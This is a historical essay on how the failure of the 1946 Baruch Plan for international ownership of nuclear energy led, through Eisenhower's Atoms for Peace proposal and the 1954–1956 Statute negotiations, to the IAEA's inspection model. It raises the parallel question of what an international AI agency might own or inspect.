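# From International Ownership to Inspection: How the Failure of the Baruch Plan Shaped the IAEA, and What the Contrast Means for an AI Agency

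## The 1946 plan for an international owner of nuclear energy, and its failure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that countries do not use their nuclear material and plants to make weapons. Its inspectors visit the plants, compare the operators' records with their own measurements, and report to a board of member states. The plants belong to the countries or to companies in them. In an inspection model like this one, states or companies run a dangerous activity and an international body checks what they do.

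In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States made its first proposal for a nuclear agency, an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. No country, including the United States, would have kept its own plants for making bomb material. This is the ownership model. The proposal is known as the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations. Ten of the twelve governments on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a version of it, but the Soviet Union did not, and by the end of 1949 the plan had failed.

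People who want an international agency for artificial intelligence face the same choice between international ownership and inspection, and some have looked to the events of 1946 for guidance. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about AI and other technologies, partly because it is a rare case in which influential people in a state with a monopoly on a new weapon seriously considered giving up that monopoly.

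### From uranium ore to bomb material

The American plan grew out of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which five consultants wrote for the State Department in early 1946. The consultants began with the physics and urged policymakers to work through it themselves. The report is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

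A nuclear bomb releases its energy through a chain reaction. A neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split more nuclei. Uranium is the only natural substance that can keep such a reaction going, so every route to a bomb starts at a uranium mine. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process.

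Mined uranium can be turned into material for a bomb in two ways. The first, enrichment, raises the small share of uranium-235 in natural uranium, which is mostly the heavier uranium-238. The two kinds are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to sort them by their slight difference in mass, which is slow and expensive. The American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used vast amounts of power. The second way uses a reactor, which keeps a chain reaction going at a steady rate. Inside it, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, a different element, which a chemical plant can then separate from the used fuel. This separation is called reprocessing, and the Americans did it at Hanford, in Washington State. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are both fissile material, meaning that they can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. A country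 that has enough of either still has to build the weapon.

Both routes can also serve civilian purposes. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can keep enriching uranium until it is suitable for a bomb. A reactor that makes plutonium also produces heat that can generate electricity, and a reactor built to generate electricity makes plutonium if it contains uranium-238. An observer at the mine or the reactor cannot tell whether the owner wants weapons or electricity. This overlap causes nearly every difficulty in nuclear control, and experts in 1946 agreed that it existed. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, quotes the UN commission's scientific committee making the same point.

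### Why the consultants gave up on inspectors alone

After seven weeks, Barnard and colleagues concluded unanimously that a treaty offered no prospect of security if it outlawed the bomb, let each country develop nuclear power as it liked, and relied on inspectors to catch cheating. They say they had started with this idea, which was the obvious one. The group consisted of three company executives, the head of a public power authority (Lilienthal), and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

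Some of the consultants' reasons were technical. Inspectors would have to watch every stage of every path from ore to weapon, because outside checks at any single point would not be reliable enough on their own. The consultants cited an estimate that one diffusion enrichment plant in national hands would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. They would also have to know the field as well as the operators did, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

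The consultants gave more weight to human reasons. They doubted that good engineers would take a job that consisted of auditing and suspicion, and they compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. They expected large numbers of foreigners with legal immunities, asking questions in mines and factories, to cause resentment everywhere and to be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". They called national rivalry the heart of the difficulty. If every country may build enrichment plants and reactors, every country comes within reach of a bomb, and its neighbours' fear gives them a motive to start secret work of their own. On this view, a treaty that allowed national plants and relied on inspectors to police them would itself push countries to break it.

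The argument from rivalry is the strongest of these, because it does not depend on figures and better instruments would not answer it. The consultants did not show how anyone had arrived at the figure of 300, which applies to one kind of plant under a system with no other safeguard, and their view of recruitment was a guess. According to Wu, two members of Acheson's committee, the chemist and Harvard president James Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the consultants had played down inspection too much. Lilienthal softened some passages, but the tone on inspection stayed negative.

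### What ownership was supposed to change

Under a treaty that bans nuclear weapons but lets nations mine uranium, an inspector who finds a mine must still work out what its owner intends to do with the ore. If only an international authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation whatever its stated purpose, and the inspector only has to find it. Barnard and colleagues made the same point about enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Inspectors can therefore detect a violation as early as the mining stage, years before there is a bomb. Ownership would also keep the authority's staff expert, because they would run the industry rather than just audit it.

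The consultants named their body the Atomic Development Authority, and they divided nuclear work between it and the states as follows.

| Activity | Who does the work | What the Authority controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining of uranium and thorium | The Authority | It owns or leases the deposits, runs the mines and refineries, and keeps surveying for new ore |
| Enrichment | The Authority | It owns and runs the plants |
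| Plutonium-producing reactors and reprocessing | The Authority | It owns and runs the plants, and disposes of the power they give off |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | It alone may do this |
| Power reactors using "denatured" fuel | States and companies | It licenses them, reviews the designs, leases out the fuel and visits often |
| Small reactors for research or for making radioactive materials | States and companies | It licenses them and leases out the fuel, with little inspection |
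| Radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Anyone | Nothing beyond its role as a supplier |

The plan kept inspection in a smaller and friendlier form. Engineers from the Authority's development branches would visit licensed power reactors to give advice and would inspect them at the same time. The consultants tentatively suggested that if the Authority suspected secret work at a place it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country for access.

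The division between the Authority's work and everyone else's depended heavily on denaturing, which meant mixing something into fissile material to make it unusable in bombs but still usable as fuel. The consultants knew that a determined country could reverse the process, and they estimated that it would take two or three years to turn material diverted from one power reactor into a small number of bombs. Baruch told the UN that the public had overestimated the method, and in 1972 Wu judged that nobody had yet demonstrated it in practice. Without denaturing, the Authority would also have to run the power reactors, and its share of the world's nuclear power would rise from about half to nearly all. The consultants expected the division to change and wanted the Authority to keep revising it.

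The consultants were also too confident about monitoring mines. They believed that rich uranium deposits occur only under special geological conditions, which would limit the areas to watch. As Wu notes, prospectors later found uranium in places nobody had expected in 1946. The consultants admitted that some risk of secret mining would remain under any system, but argued that the whole effort from mine to bomb was too vast to hide.

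Any international plant would be in some country, whose government could seize it. Barnard and colleagues did not think the Authority could defend a plant against that country's army. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those within its borders, the others would have equivalents within theirs. International ownership would thus give the other countries warning and a fair start in the arms race that followed. Acheson and Conant described the scheme mainly as a warning device. The consultants called their work a place to begin and left many practical questions open, such as how to compensate countries for their ore and how an international body should sell electricity inside a national economy.

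### Baruch's version and the Soviet answer

Baruch adopted most of this design in his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance, for any country that seized one of the Authority's plants, held fissile material illegally or possessed a bomb. No great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once controls were working and the penalties were in place. Acheson's committee, in its letter introducing the March report, had already left the United States free to go on making bombs after the Authority opened, so this was a limited change. After lobbying by mining executives, Baruch also weakened the proposal on mines, speaking of "dominion" over raw materials instead of outright ownership.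 Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, demanded the opposite order. Governments would first agree to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and a system of control would follow. He refused any change to the veto.

### Deadlock

Each side asked the other to go first. Baruch's timetable required the Soviet Union to open its territory and forgo a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs in exchange for a promise, before the means of checking it had been worked out. On 31 December 1946 the commission sent the Security Council a report that largely followed the American proposals. Ten members had voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. A second report in 1947 also failed to produce an agreement, and the third, in May 1948, recorded an impasse.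 The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution to approve all three reports, and the General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949.

By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. Wu records that in 1945 Conant and the presidential science adviser Vannevar Bush estimated that the Soviets would need three to four years to test one, while Groves estimated twenty.

Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", but he also objected to the proposed inspections as incompatible with the sovereignty of states. Soviet negotiators later conceded at most periodic inspection of plants that a country had declared, with no inspectors permanently stationed there. The 1946 record therefore gives little reason to think that a strict inspection treaty would have passed where the Baruch Plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe regard the failure as overdetermined, because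 the two powers had clashing interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. They add that historians have written much less about the Soviet side, so this account largely reflects the American one. If it is right, better drafting would not have saved the plan, and the plan's failure does not show whether an international owner could have done the job.

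The Soviet test changed what a later proposal could contain, because the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly to trade for other countries' restraint. President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal asked for much less than the 1946 plan had.

### The decisions a designer has to make

Anyone who sets out to build an agency of this kind has to settle a series of questions, and the nuclear designers met them in roughly this order:

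1. Which activities should the agency own, and which can it safely leave to states? (The question of 1946.)
2. If a rival refuses the full plan, what smaller offer might it accept?
3. What rights should the founding treaty give the agency: to hold dangerous material itself, or only to inspect it in other hands?
4. Which countries and which plants will those rights cover in practice, and what will make governments submit to them?
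5. How does an inspector count the material, and how much can go missing before anyone can be sure of it?
6. How does the agency find what a government has not declared, and who acts when it does?
7. Are there steps, enrichment and plutonium above all, where inspection is weak enough to justify a return to shared ownership?
8. For AI, which of these powers would an agency need, and is there anything that it could own or count as the nuclear agencies hoped to own or count uranium?

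## Making a smaller offer: Atoms for Peace, 1953

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The agency would have held only what governments chose to give it. Governments would have kept everything else that the Baruch Plan had meant to place under international control: the mines, enrichment plants, reactors and, for the time being, the bombs. The speech and the programme that followed are known as Atoms for Peace, and the speech started the negotiations that led to the IAEA.

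### What had changed since 1946

By 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union were building large nuclear stockpiles and working on hydrogen bombs, which use a fission bomb to fuse light atoms and produce a far larger explosion. Britain had tested a nuclear bomb in October 1952 but had hardly any in stock. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union followed in August 1953 with a test of 0.4 megatons, about 20 times the yield of the first Soviet bomb, according to NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021).

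American officials had also changed their minds about what to fear. In 1946 they had thought that a few bombs could decide a war. NSC 68, a strategy paper that the National Security Council produced for President Truman in April 1950, set the danger point at 200 Soviet bombs and expected the Soviet Union to have them by mid-1954. It assumed that about half would reach their targets, and that 100 bombs on the 100 largest American cities would cripple the industry the country relied on to win a long war. On this view, an agreement that left many bombs in place could still be worth having if it kept the Soviet stockpile too small for such an attack.

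The third change was that nobody could any longer check how much material each side had already made. In 1946 an international authority could have started its accounts near zero, because only one country had produced fissile material, and for only about two years. By 1953 both sides had been producing it in secret for years. An inspector at a plant can measure what it produces after he arrives, but for earlier production he has only the operator's records. If those records cover enough material for a thousand bombs, an error of a few per cent amounts to dozens of bombs. Any treaty requiring both sides to surrender all their material, or to cut down to an agreed level, would have relied on each side's own declaration of what it had.

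### From a disarmament panel to a pool of material

In the spring of 1952 the Truman administration, still formally defending the Baruch Plan, appointed a panel of consultants to find a different approach. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped write the 1946 design, chaired the panel. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Vannevar Bush and the CIA's Allen Dulles among the members.

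The panel reported in January 1953, the month Eisenhower took office. Its members wanted an agreement that would shrink stockpiles and bomber fleets until neither side had to fear a sudden knockout. They estimated that the Soviet Union would need between 600 and 15,000 bombs to knock out the United States, and thought it might have 600 within a few years. The range was wide partly because they did not know how many bombers American defences could stop. They concluded that checks on any limits would have to be unintrusive, since Moscow would otherwise refuse them as it had refused the Baruch Plan. They also urged the next president to tell the public more about the arms race.

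Eisenhower ordered a series of speeches, code-named Operation Candor, to set out the nuclear facts. C. D. Jackson, a former publisher of *Fortune* and Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, ran the operation with help from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Jackson and others found draft after draft too grim to deliver.

The hopeful element came from Eisenhower himself. In a September 1953 memorandum sent through his national security assistant, Robert Cutler, he asked Strauss to consider having the United States and the Soviet Union each give a fixed amount of fissile material to the United Nations for peaceful purposes. Jackson (1955), in *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Proposal*, also credited the president with the idea but dated the memorandum to August.

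Strauss (1953), in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, replied on 17 September that the scheme deserved study but was impractical for the moment, because Washington knew too little about Soviet stocks and output. That was a serious difficulty if the aim was to choose an amount that the Americans could spare and the Soviets could not, since doing so required a rough estimate of what the Soviets had.

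According to NuclearPolicy101, Strauss also suggested dissolving the donated material in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker of it to make one bomb, and he warned that the pool would not postpone a knockout blow for long once the Soviets had true hydrogen bombs. Such bombs need only a fraction of the fissile material for a given number of high-yield weapons. Eisenhower went ahead anyway, and Jackson and Strauss worked his idea into a speech during the autumn.

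### What Eisenhower proposed

The speech opened in the spirit of Candor. Eisenhower (1953) told the delegates in *Atoms for Peace* that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945 and that its stockpile was many times more powerful than all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He added that even a vast lead in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. His proposal came near the end and took up only a few paragraphs.

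Eisenhower proposed that the "governments principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, make joint contributions of ordinary uranium and fissile material from their own stockpiles, starting at once and continuing "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence". He left the ratio between the contributions to private talks, so the speech did not include the equal, fixed amount from September. He expected the first contributions to be small.

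The agency would impound, store and protect the material in what Eisenhower called a bank, which he promised scientists could make "essentially immune to surprise seizure". The consultants of 1946 had made no such promise about their international plants, and whoever seized a plant could keep using it to make bomb material. A bank of diluted material, of the kind Strauss had in mind, would be much less useful to anyone who seized it.

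Eisenhower said the agency's more important responsibility would be to allocate the material to peaceful projects. It would bring together experts to apply atomic energy to agriculture and medicine. A special purpose would be to supply electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world".

Eisenhower said that governments could begin the plan "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at a worldwide system of inspection and control. The agency would only have to weigh and test the material it received. It would not need to know how much a donor had kept, where the rest was, or whether the donor's plants were still running. Donors would give up no right to make bombs, so inspectors would have no secret bomb programme to look for in their territory. The plan therefore did not need Baruch's penalties or his limit on the veto, to which Gromyko had strongly objected.

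This simplicity meant that the agency could never tell whether the donors' arsenals were shrinking. Yet Eisenhower told the Assembly that he would submit to Congress any plan that would, among other things, "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles".

### Equal contributions from unequal stockpiles

The following example uses hypothetical figures, not estimates of the real American and Soviet holdings, to illustrate how such a pool could affect two rival stockpiles. Each country makes a single contribution of 40 kilograms of fissile material to the agency.

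| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock before the contribution | 1,000 kg | 200 kg |
| Yearly production | 200 kg | 50 kg |
| Contribution | 40 kg | 40 kg |
| Share of stock given up | 4% | 20% |
| Stock just afterwards | 960 kg | 160 kg |
| Time needed to replace the contribution | about 10 weeks | about 42 weeks |
| Stock one year later | 1,160 kg | 210 kg |

Country A has five times as much as Country B before the contribution and six times as much just after it. The ratio rises whatever the figures. If the stocks are *A* and *B*, with *A* the larger, and each side gives the same amount *x*, smaller than *B*, then (*A* − *x*)/(*B* − *x*) is always greater than *A*/*B*. The difference in kilograms stays the same, at 800 in the example, but the smaller holder gives up a larger share of its stock and takes longer to replace what it gave.

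The pool also puts no cap on production. In this example, both countries have more material after a year than they started with, because their plants have kept running. A country's stock falls only if it contributes more each year than it produces. If each country gave 50 kilograms a year, Country B's stock would stay at 200 kilograms while Country A's grew by 150 kilograms a year. Stopping Country A's growth would require each country to give 200 kilograms a year, and Country B would run out in sixteen months.

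Contributions in proportion to stocks would be fairer. If Country A gave 100 kilograms and Country B gave 20, the ratio between their stocks would stay at five to one. But setting those shares requires knowing what each country holds, which would bring back the inspection the plan was meant to avoid. Equal contributions don't require that knowledge, so they were the natural choice for a plan without inspectors. They also happened to favor the country with the larger stock.

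According to NuclearPolicy101, Eisenhower reckoned that the United States could contribute fissile material without losing its lead, while the Soviet Union would have to give up so much that it could never build a knockout force. He and later his staff called the scheme "Baruch by the backdoor". His reasoning about the American lead holds up better than his reasoning about the Soviet force, because contributions keep a stockpile from growing much only if they come close to what the plants produce, and Eisenhower had announced small ones. Soviet officials also understood the value of a head start. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* reports that when the United States later proposed ending production of fissile material for weapons, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin objected that the Americans had been producing it for five years longer.

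### Why Eisenhower made the offer

Historians disagree about the motive, and American officials gave several at once. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), a confidential draft by people close to the talks, lists the appeal to world opinion first, because the speech helped counter a successful Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons. It then lists a humanitarian wish to spread the benefits of atomic energy, followed by the possibility of "siphoning" material away from weapons.

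The speech can be read as a first step towards arms control. The idea began as a question about quantities of bomb material, soon after a panel had recommended smaller stockpiles, and John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, was still defending it to Congress as arms control in 1956. But the administration had quickly dropped this claim in diplomatic exchanges. When Soviet diplomats complained that the pool would hardly reduce anyone's arsenal, Dulles answered on 1 May 1954, less than five months after the speech, that the United States had never intended the pool to control atomic weapons. The administration still hoped that cooperation on an easier subject would improve the atmosphere for disarmament talks. That hope may have been sincere, but it was a much smaller aim than the one Eisenhower had put to the Assembly.

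Ira Chernus, a scholar of Eisenhower's rhetoric, gives more weight to psychological warfare. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* treats the speech itself as an act of policy. *Candor and Korea* describes a campaign aimed at Americans as well, run by officials who feared that talk of peace would make the public unwilling to pay for a long cold war.

The slow preparations support him. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Merchant, 1954), a record by one of Dulles's assistant secretaries, shows Dulles apologising to the British ambassador in late February because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had not yet approved the outline of the agency. The Soviets received it on 19 March, more than three months after the speech. Evidently nobody had worked out the agency's details before the president announced it. The United States also stood to gain whatever Moscow did, since a Soviet refusal would look bad in poorer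 countries that hoped for nuclear power.

Some of the evidence fits this reading less well. Eisenhower raised the idea privately months before the speech. In a top-secret telegram of 29 December, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Dulles (1953) told the ambassador in Moscow to approach the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in person and orally. A secret approach could not win public approval, so at least some of the people involved seem to have wanted an agreement.

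The historians Mara Drogan and John Krige look at what the United States gained by supplying other countries with reactors, fuel and training, which opened markets for American industry and tied friendly governments to American technology. Much of what happened in 1954 fits this account. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to allow cooperation abroad, and in September Dulles announced a school in the United States to train foreign students on reactors. The account explains the speech itself less well. According to NuclearPolicy101, Eisenhower doubted that economical nuclear power was possible and thought it at least a decade away, which fits poorly with a wish to promote an export industry. Exports do explain why the programme survived Soviet resistance, since selling a research reactor to an ally did not require Moscow's consent.

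Psychological warfare best explains the speech as Eisenhower gave it, which described the danger at length and offered a short, unfinished plan. It explains less well why the September proposal fixed the amount of material, which makes sense only if someone was thinking about the size of the Soviet stockpile.

### The Soviet replies

The Soviets first answered on 21 December 1953. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1953) reported the next day that Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, read the answer as accepting the proposal for an agency. He also expected the Soviets to ask all participants for a pledge, under strict international control, not to use atomic weapons.

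Discussion of that pledge took up much of the following year. In January the Soviets agreed to talk on condition that meetings alternate between discussing the agency and discussing a ban on nuclear weapons. At a conference in Berlin on 30 January, Molotov gave Dulles a draft declaration in which five governments, including communist China, would unconditionally renounce the use of such weapons. Dulles refused to join any conference that treated the Chinese government as a power with special responsibility for peace. In March the two sides agreed to continue the talks between themselves.

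The American outline of 19 March described an agency that would receive, store and allocate material, check donors' deliveries in its own laboratories, and spread technical information. Molotov's reply in Geneva on 27 April largely ignored these details and attacked the underlying idea. He argued that the amounts governments were likely to give would not reduce what went into weapons, and that the scheme might lead the world to neglect the more urgent task of banning them. The CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* notes that the Soviet newspaper made the same case on 29 May, in the first public rejection of the plan.

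The Soviet memorandum of 27 April also objected on technical grounds that generating electricity from atomic energy on an industrial scale produces weapon material as a by-product. An agency that helped countries to build power reactors would therefore increase the world's supply of such material, with nothing to limit it.

The physics was right, and the consultants of 1946 would have recognised it. Even if the agency's own stock is secure in its bank, a country that borrows uranium fuel for a power reactor will have new plutonium in its used fuel. According to NuclearPolicy101, Eisenhower and Strauss had worked out how to protect the donated material but had not considered the plutonium that power plants would make.

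In *Early International Nuclear Controls*, Sokolski attributes the oversight to the administration's focus on the threat of hundreds of Soviet bombs, beside which a few bombs' worth of plutonium in a third country looked minor. He thinks this was a serious mistake, partly because a few weapons could set off a much larger war.

Dulles answered the Soviet memorandum on 1 May, and a formal note followed on 9 July. The Americans said that ways could be devised to prevent anyone from diverting material from power reactors, and that some peaceful uses involved no weapon-grade material. They argued that the pledge, being only a promise on paper, might make war more likely, because an aggressor could hope it would delay a nuclear response. They added that the United States felt free to build the agency with other countries, and that the Soviet Union would always be welcome to join.

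The American reply about reactors made a promise but gave no method for keeping it. Finding out whether a reactor's plutonium has been diverted requires someone to visit the reactor and check the fuel, so the reply implied a return to inspection. Dulles nevertheless told the General Assembly on 23 September that the plan's merit was that it did not depend on "an elaborate surveillance". The State Department history later acknowledged that the president had not mentioned safeguards explicitly, but described the need for them as implicit in his theme.

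At the State Department, Robert Bowie's policy planning staff took the objection more seriously. They recommended that the new agency build and run multinational centres for making nuclear fuel, so that developing countries would not need to enrich uranium or separate plutonium themselves. This came close to the ownership model of 1946. NuclearPolicy101 calls the proposal sound in theory but ambitious, since the agency did not yet exist and only four countries knew how to do the work.

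The Soviet position softened in the autumn. On 22 September the Soviets offered to examine American ideas for preventing diversion, and for the first time said what they wanted from an agency: no state should be privileged in it, its powers should not harm any member's security, and it should report to the Security Council and the General Assembly. On 3 November the United States proposed that experts from both countries study diversion from power reactors. In their reply of 29 November, the Soviets raised the plutonium problem for the third time and accepted the study. They also no longer required a pledge against using nuclear weapons before cooperating on peaceful uses.

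The Soviet Union did not say until July 1955 how much fissile material it would give the agency. But by the end of 1954, it and the United States had begun to agree that someone would have to monitor the reactors the agency helped build. Most of those reactors would be in countries without nuclear weapons, while American and Soviet weapons plants would remain closed to inspectors.

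## Negotiating the Statute, 1954–1956: from holding nuclear material to inspecting it

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, went through three versions in fourteen months. Eight governments led by the United States circulated the first on 22 August 1955. Twelve governments, now including the Soviet Union and India, agreed on the second in April 1956, and a conference of 82 states completed the third in New York that October. Across these versions, the agency gained detailed rights to inspect the projects it helped and lost much of the role Eisenhower had given it as a holder of nuclear material.

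In *Atoms for Peace: The New International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), Bernhard Bechhoefer and Eric Stein compare the three texts. Both had advised the American negotiators, so their article is close to the events but gives other governments' reasons mostly as the US government understood them.

### Eight governments write a first draft

In the summer of 1954, after its exchange with the Soviet Union stalled over the pledge against nuclear weapons, the United States decided to found the agency without the Soviets if necessary. It brought in Britain and Canada first, then France, Belgium and South Africa, and later Australia and Portugal. According to the State Department history, adding Australia and Portugal completed the list of countries outside the Soviet bloc that produced uranium in quantity. The group had no members from Asia or Latin America. American officials expected complaints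 about this at the United Nations and considered inviting India and Brazil, but felt that eight governments were already a lot for drafting a treaty.

Early American plans had the agency own the donated material and keep it in its own stores. The Soviet absence made this unattractive because, as Ozga (2001) explains in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, the pool would have drawn down American stocks alone. The next American draft made the agency mainly a broker, or "clearing house", which would find a supplier for a country that wanted fuel and have the fuel sent there directly. Holding the fuel itself, as a bank would, would have given the agency something to withhold from a country that broke the rules.

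Britain and Canada had never cared much for the bank. The draft that the three governments worked out by March 1955 allowed the agency to act in either way. The draft provided for inspection only in general terms and did not list it among the agency's functions. Morehead Patterson, the American ambassador for the talks, wanted a broad constitution whose details the agency could settle after it opened, because arguing over them first would delay the opening.

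The eight argued most about the Board of Governors, the body that would run the agency. They considered giving members votes in proportion to their contributions, but technical experts advised that nobody could compare the value of such different materials. They also considered permanent seats for the most advanced countries, but dropped the idea when all eight asked for one. In the August 1955 draft, they settled on a Board of about sixteen members. Five seats would go to the main contributors of fissile material and technical help, five to producers of uranium and thorium, and six to members elected by the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote.

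### The Soviet Union and India join

In July 1955 the Soviet Union said it would take part and offered the agency 50 kilograms of fissile material. It still seemed to want the agency to be a clearing house, with each receiving country responsible for its own material. In late August, experts from six countries, including both superpowers, met in Geneva to discuss how to stop anyone from diverting material from civilian reactors. Isidor Rabi, the physicist who led the American team, reported that the Soviet experts did not deny that inspection could work but showed no enthusiasm for it.

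On 1 October the Soviet government changed its position and accepted an agency that would take custody of material and send inspectors to the installations of countries it helped, with "due observation" of their sovereign rights. The State Department history suggests that the Geneva meeting may have been responsible. Bechhoefer and Stein point to a possible common interest, since neither superpower stood to gain if eighty countries had the bomb. The Soviet note also proposed a meeting of experts to work on the charter. Washington did not want Moscow to convene the meeting, so it sent its own invitations, adding the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to the original eight.

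American officials had reason to be uneasy about the inspection rules, and they used the months before the meeting to rewrite them. Ozga describes a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission which estimated that, even with a 90 per cent chance of detection, diversion from a power reactor could yield enough material for a weapon within five years. A task force at the commission added that the greatest assurance would require giving inspectors access to all facilities, areas and national records, an unprecedented intrusion on industry and private life. The commission did not recommend withdrawing, because it believed Britain, Canada or the Soviet Union would then become the leading exporter of reactors. Instead, officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the commission drew up the minimum safeguards they would need before giving the agency any material.

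The twelve governments met in Washington from 27 February 1956. They held eighteen sessions, according to the American representative's report, published by the National Security Archive. According to the State Department's *Working Level Meeting on the Draft Statute* (1956), the group approved its text unanimously on 18 April, although Australia, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union reserved their positions on some provisions.

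These talks gave the agency far stronger inspection powers. Under Article XII of the new draft, the agency could require countries receiving its help to submit reactor designs for approval, provide operating records and progress reports, and admit inspectors. It would also control the chemical processing of used fuel and the resulting plutonium. A new provision in Article III let two countries trading nuclear material ask the agency to apply its safeguards to the trade.

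The agency's hold on nuclear material weakened. A country that promised material could keep it at home until the agency needed it. The agency could demand that only what was "really necessary" for its own operations and research be delivered to it. The Soviet delegation had insisted on the word "really". The rest would go directly from donor to recipient unless the donor asked the agency to store it.

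The Board grew to 23 seats, ten of them elected. The outgoing Board would choose the other thirteen based on what each country could contribute and its region. The August draft had required holders of reserved seats to contribute to the agency, but the April draft dropped this condition. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada could therefore keep their seats as long as they led in nuclear technology, even if they contributed nothing.

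### Eighty-two states in New York

The conference opened at UN headquarters in late September. The twelve sponsors asked the other delegates not to change the formula for the Board, because changing one part would upset a balance that had taken two years to reach. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed more places on the Board for Africa and the Middle East and lost on a tied vote, 26 to 26, with 18 abstentions. The critics won a general review of the Statute at the General Conference's fifth annual session. The General Conference also gained the right to discuss anything within the Statute's scope, to decide matters that the Board referred to it, and to approve the appointment of the Director General, the head of the staff. A Polish proposal to let it set the agency's general policy failed by 37 votes to 24.

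Inspection rights that governments had fought over in 1946 passed with little argument. Under Article XII.A.6, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose work involves safeguarded material, as needed to account for the material and check compliance. Bechhoefer and Stein called these powers unprecedented and expected trouble when the agency used them. Switzerland secured two limits, both by 77 votes to none. Inspectors could question only people who worked with the material and equipment under safeguards, and the host government could send an official with them as long as he did not get in their way. The Philippines wanted every inspection team looking for military diversion to include a Soviet inspector and two from the other leading nuclear powers. Sweden replied that no country should have a right to be represented in the work of an international staff,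 and the Philippines did not press for a vote.

The calm is easier to understand given which governments would be inspected. A government that joined the agency agreed to pay its share of the administrative budget and to share whatever information it thought helpful. It accepted safeguards, and therefore inspectors, only if it asked for the agency's help with a project and signed an agreement for it under Article XI.

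Thailand proposed a way around this limit, and as a result Article III.A.5 allows safeguards, "at the request of a State", on any of that state's nuclear activities. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all supported the change, but none gave any sign that it would submit its own plants to safeguards.

The delegates also left the phrase "any military purpose" undefined. France wanted to confine it to nuclear explosions and the use of radioactive poisons, which would have allowed agency fuel to power submarines. India replied that a country with a weapons programme should receive no help at all, because agency fuel for its civilian reactors would free its own material for bombs, and inspectors at those reactors would find nothing wrong. This argument is sound and applies to any safeguards that cover only part of a country's nuclear industry. France withdrew its definition, and India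 did not press the one it had offered in reply.

Seventy states signed the Statute on 26 October 1956. That day Lewis Strauss read a message from Eisenhower promising the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, about seventy times the British and Soviet offers combined. The uranium came from 20,000 kilograms that Washington had already set aside for peaceful use by friendly countries. In *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Bechhoefer (1959) judged that the most significant feature of the negotiations was their success.

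### India's objections and the deposit clause

Safeguards took up about half of the conference's debates, and nearly all of that time went on objections from India, whose delegates included Homi Bhabha, the physicist in charge of its atomic energy programme. The hardest question was who would control the plutonium that reactors make. Once a country has separated the plutonium from its used fuel, it has completed the slowest part of making a bomb. India had large deposits of thorium, which reactors can turn into uranium-233, another fissile material.

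Under the April draft, the agency would have decided what happened to all the plutonium and uranium-233 produced in the projects it helped. India, with Ceylon, Egypt and Indonesia, proposed that countries keep these materials for peaceful use, under the agency's safeguards. India's delegates argued that the draft gave the agency permanent power over the fuel a country could have. They said a Board dominated by the advanced countries might use that power for political or commercial reasons and hold back a poorer country's development.

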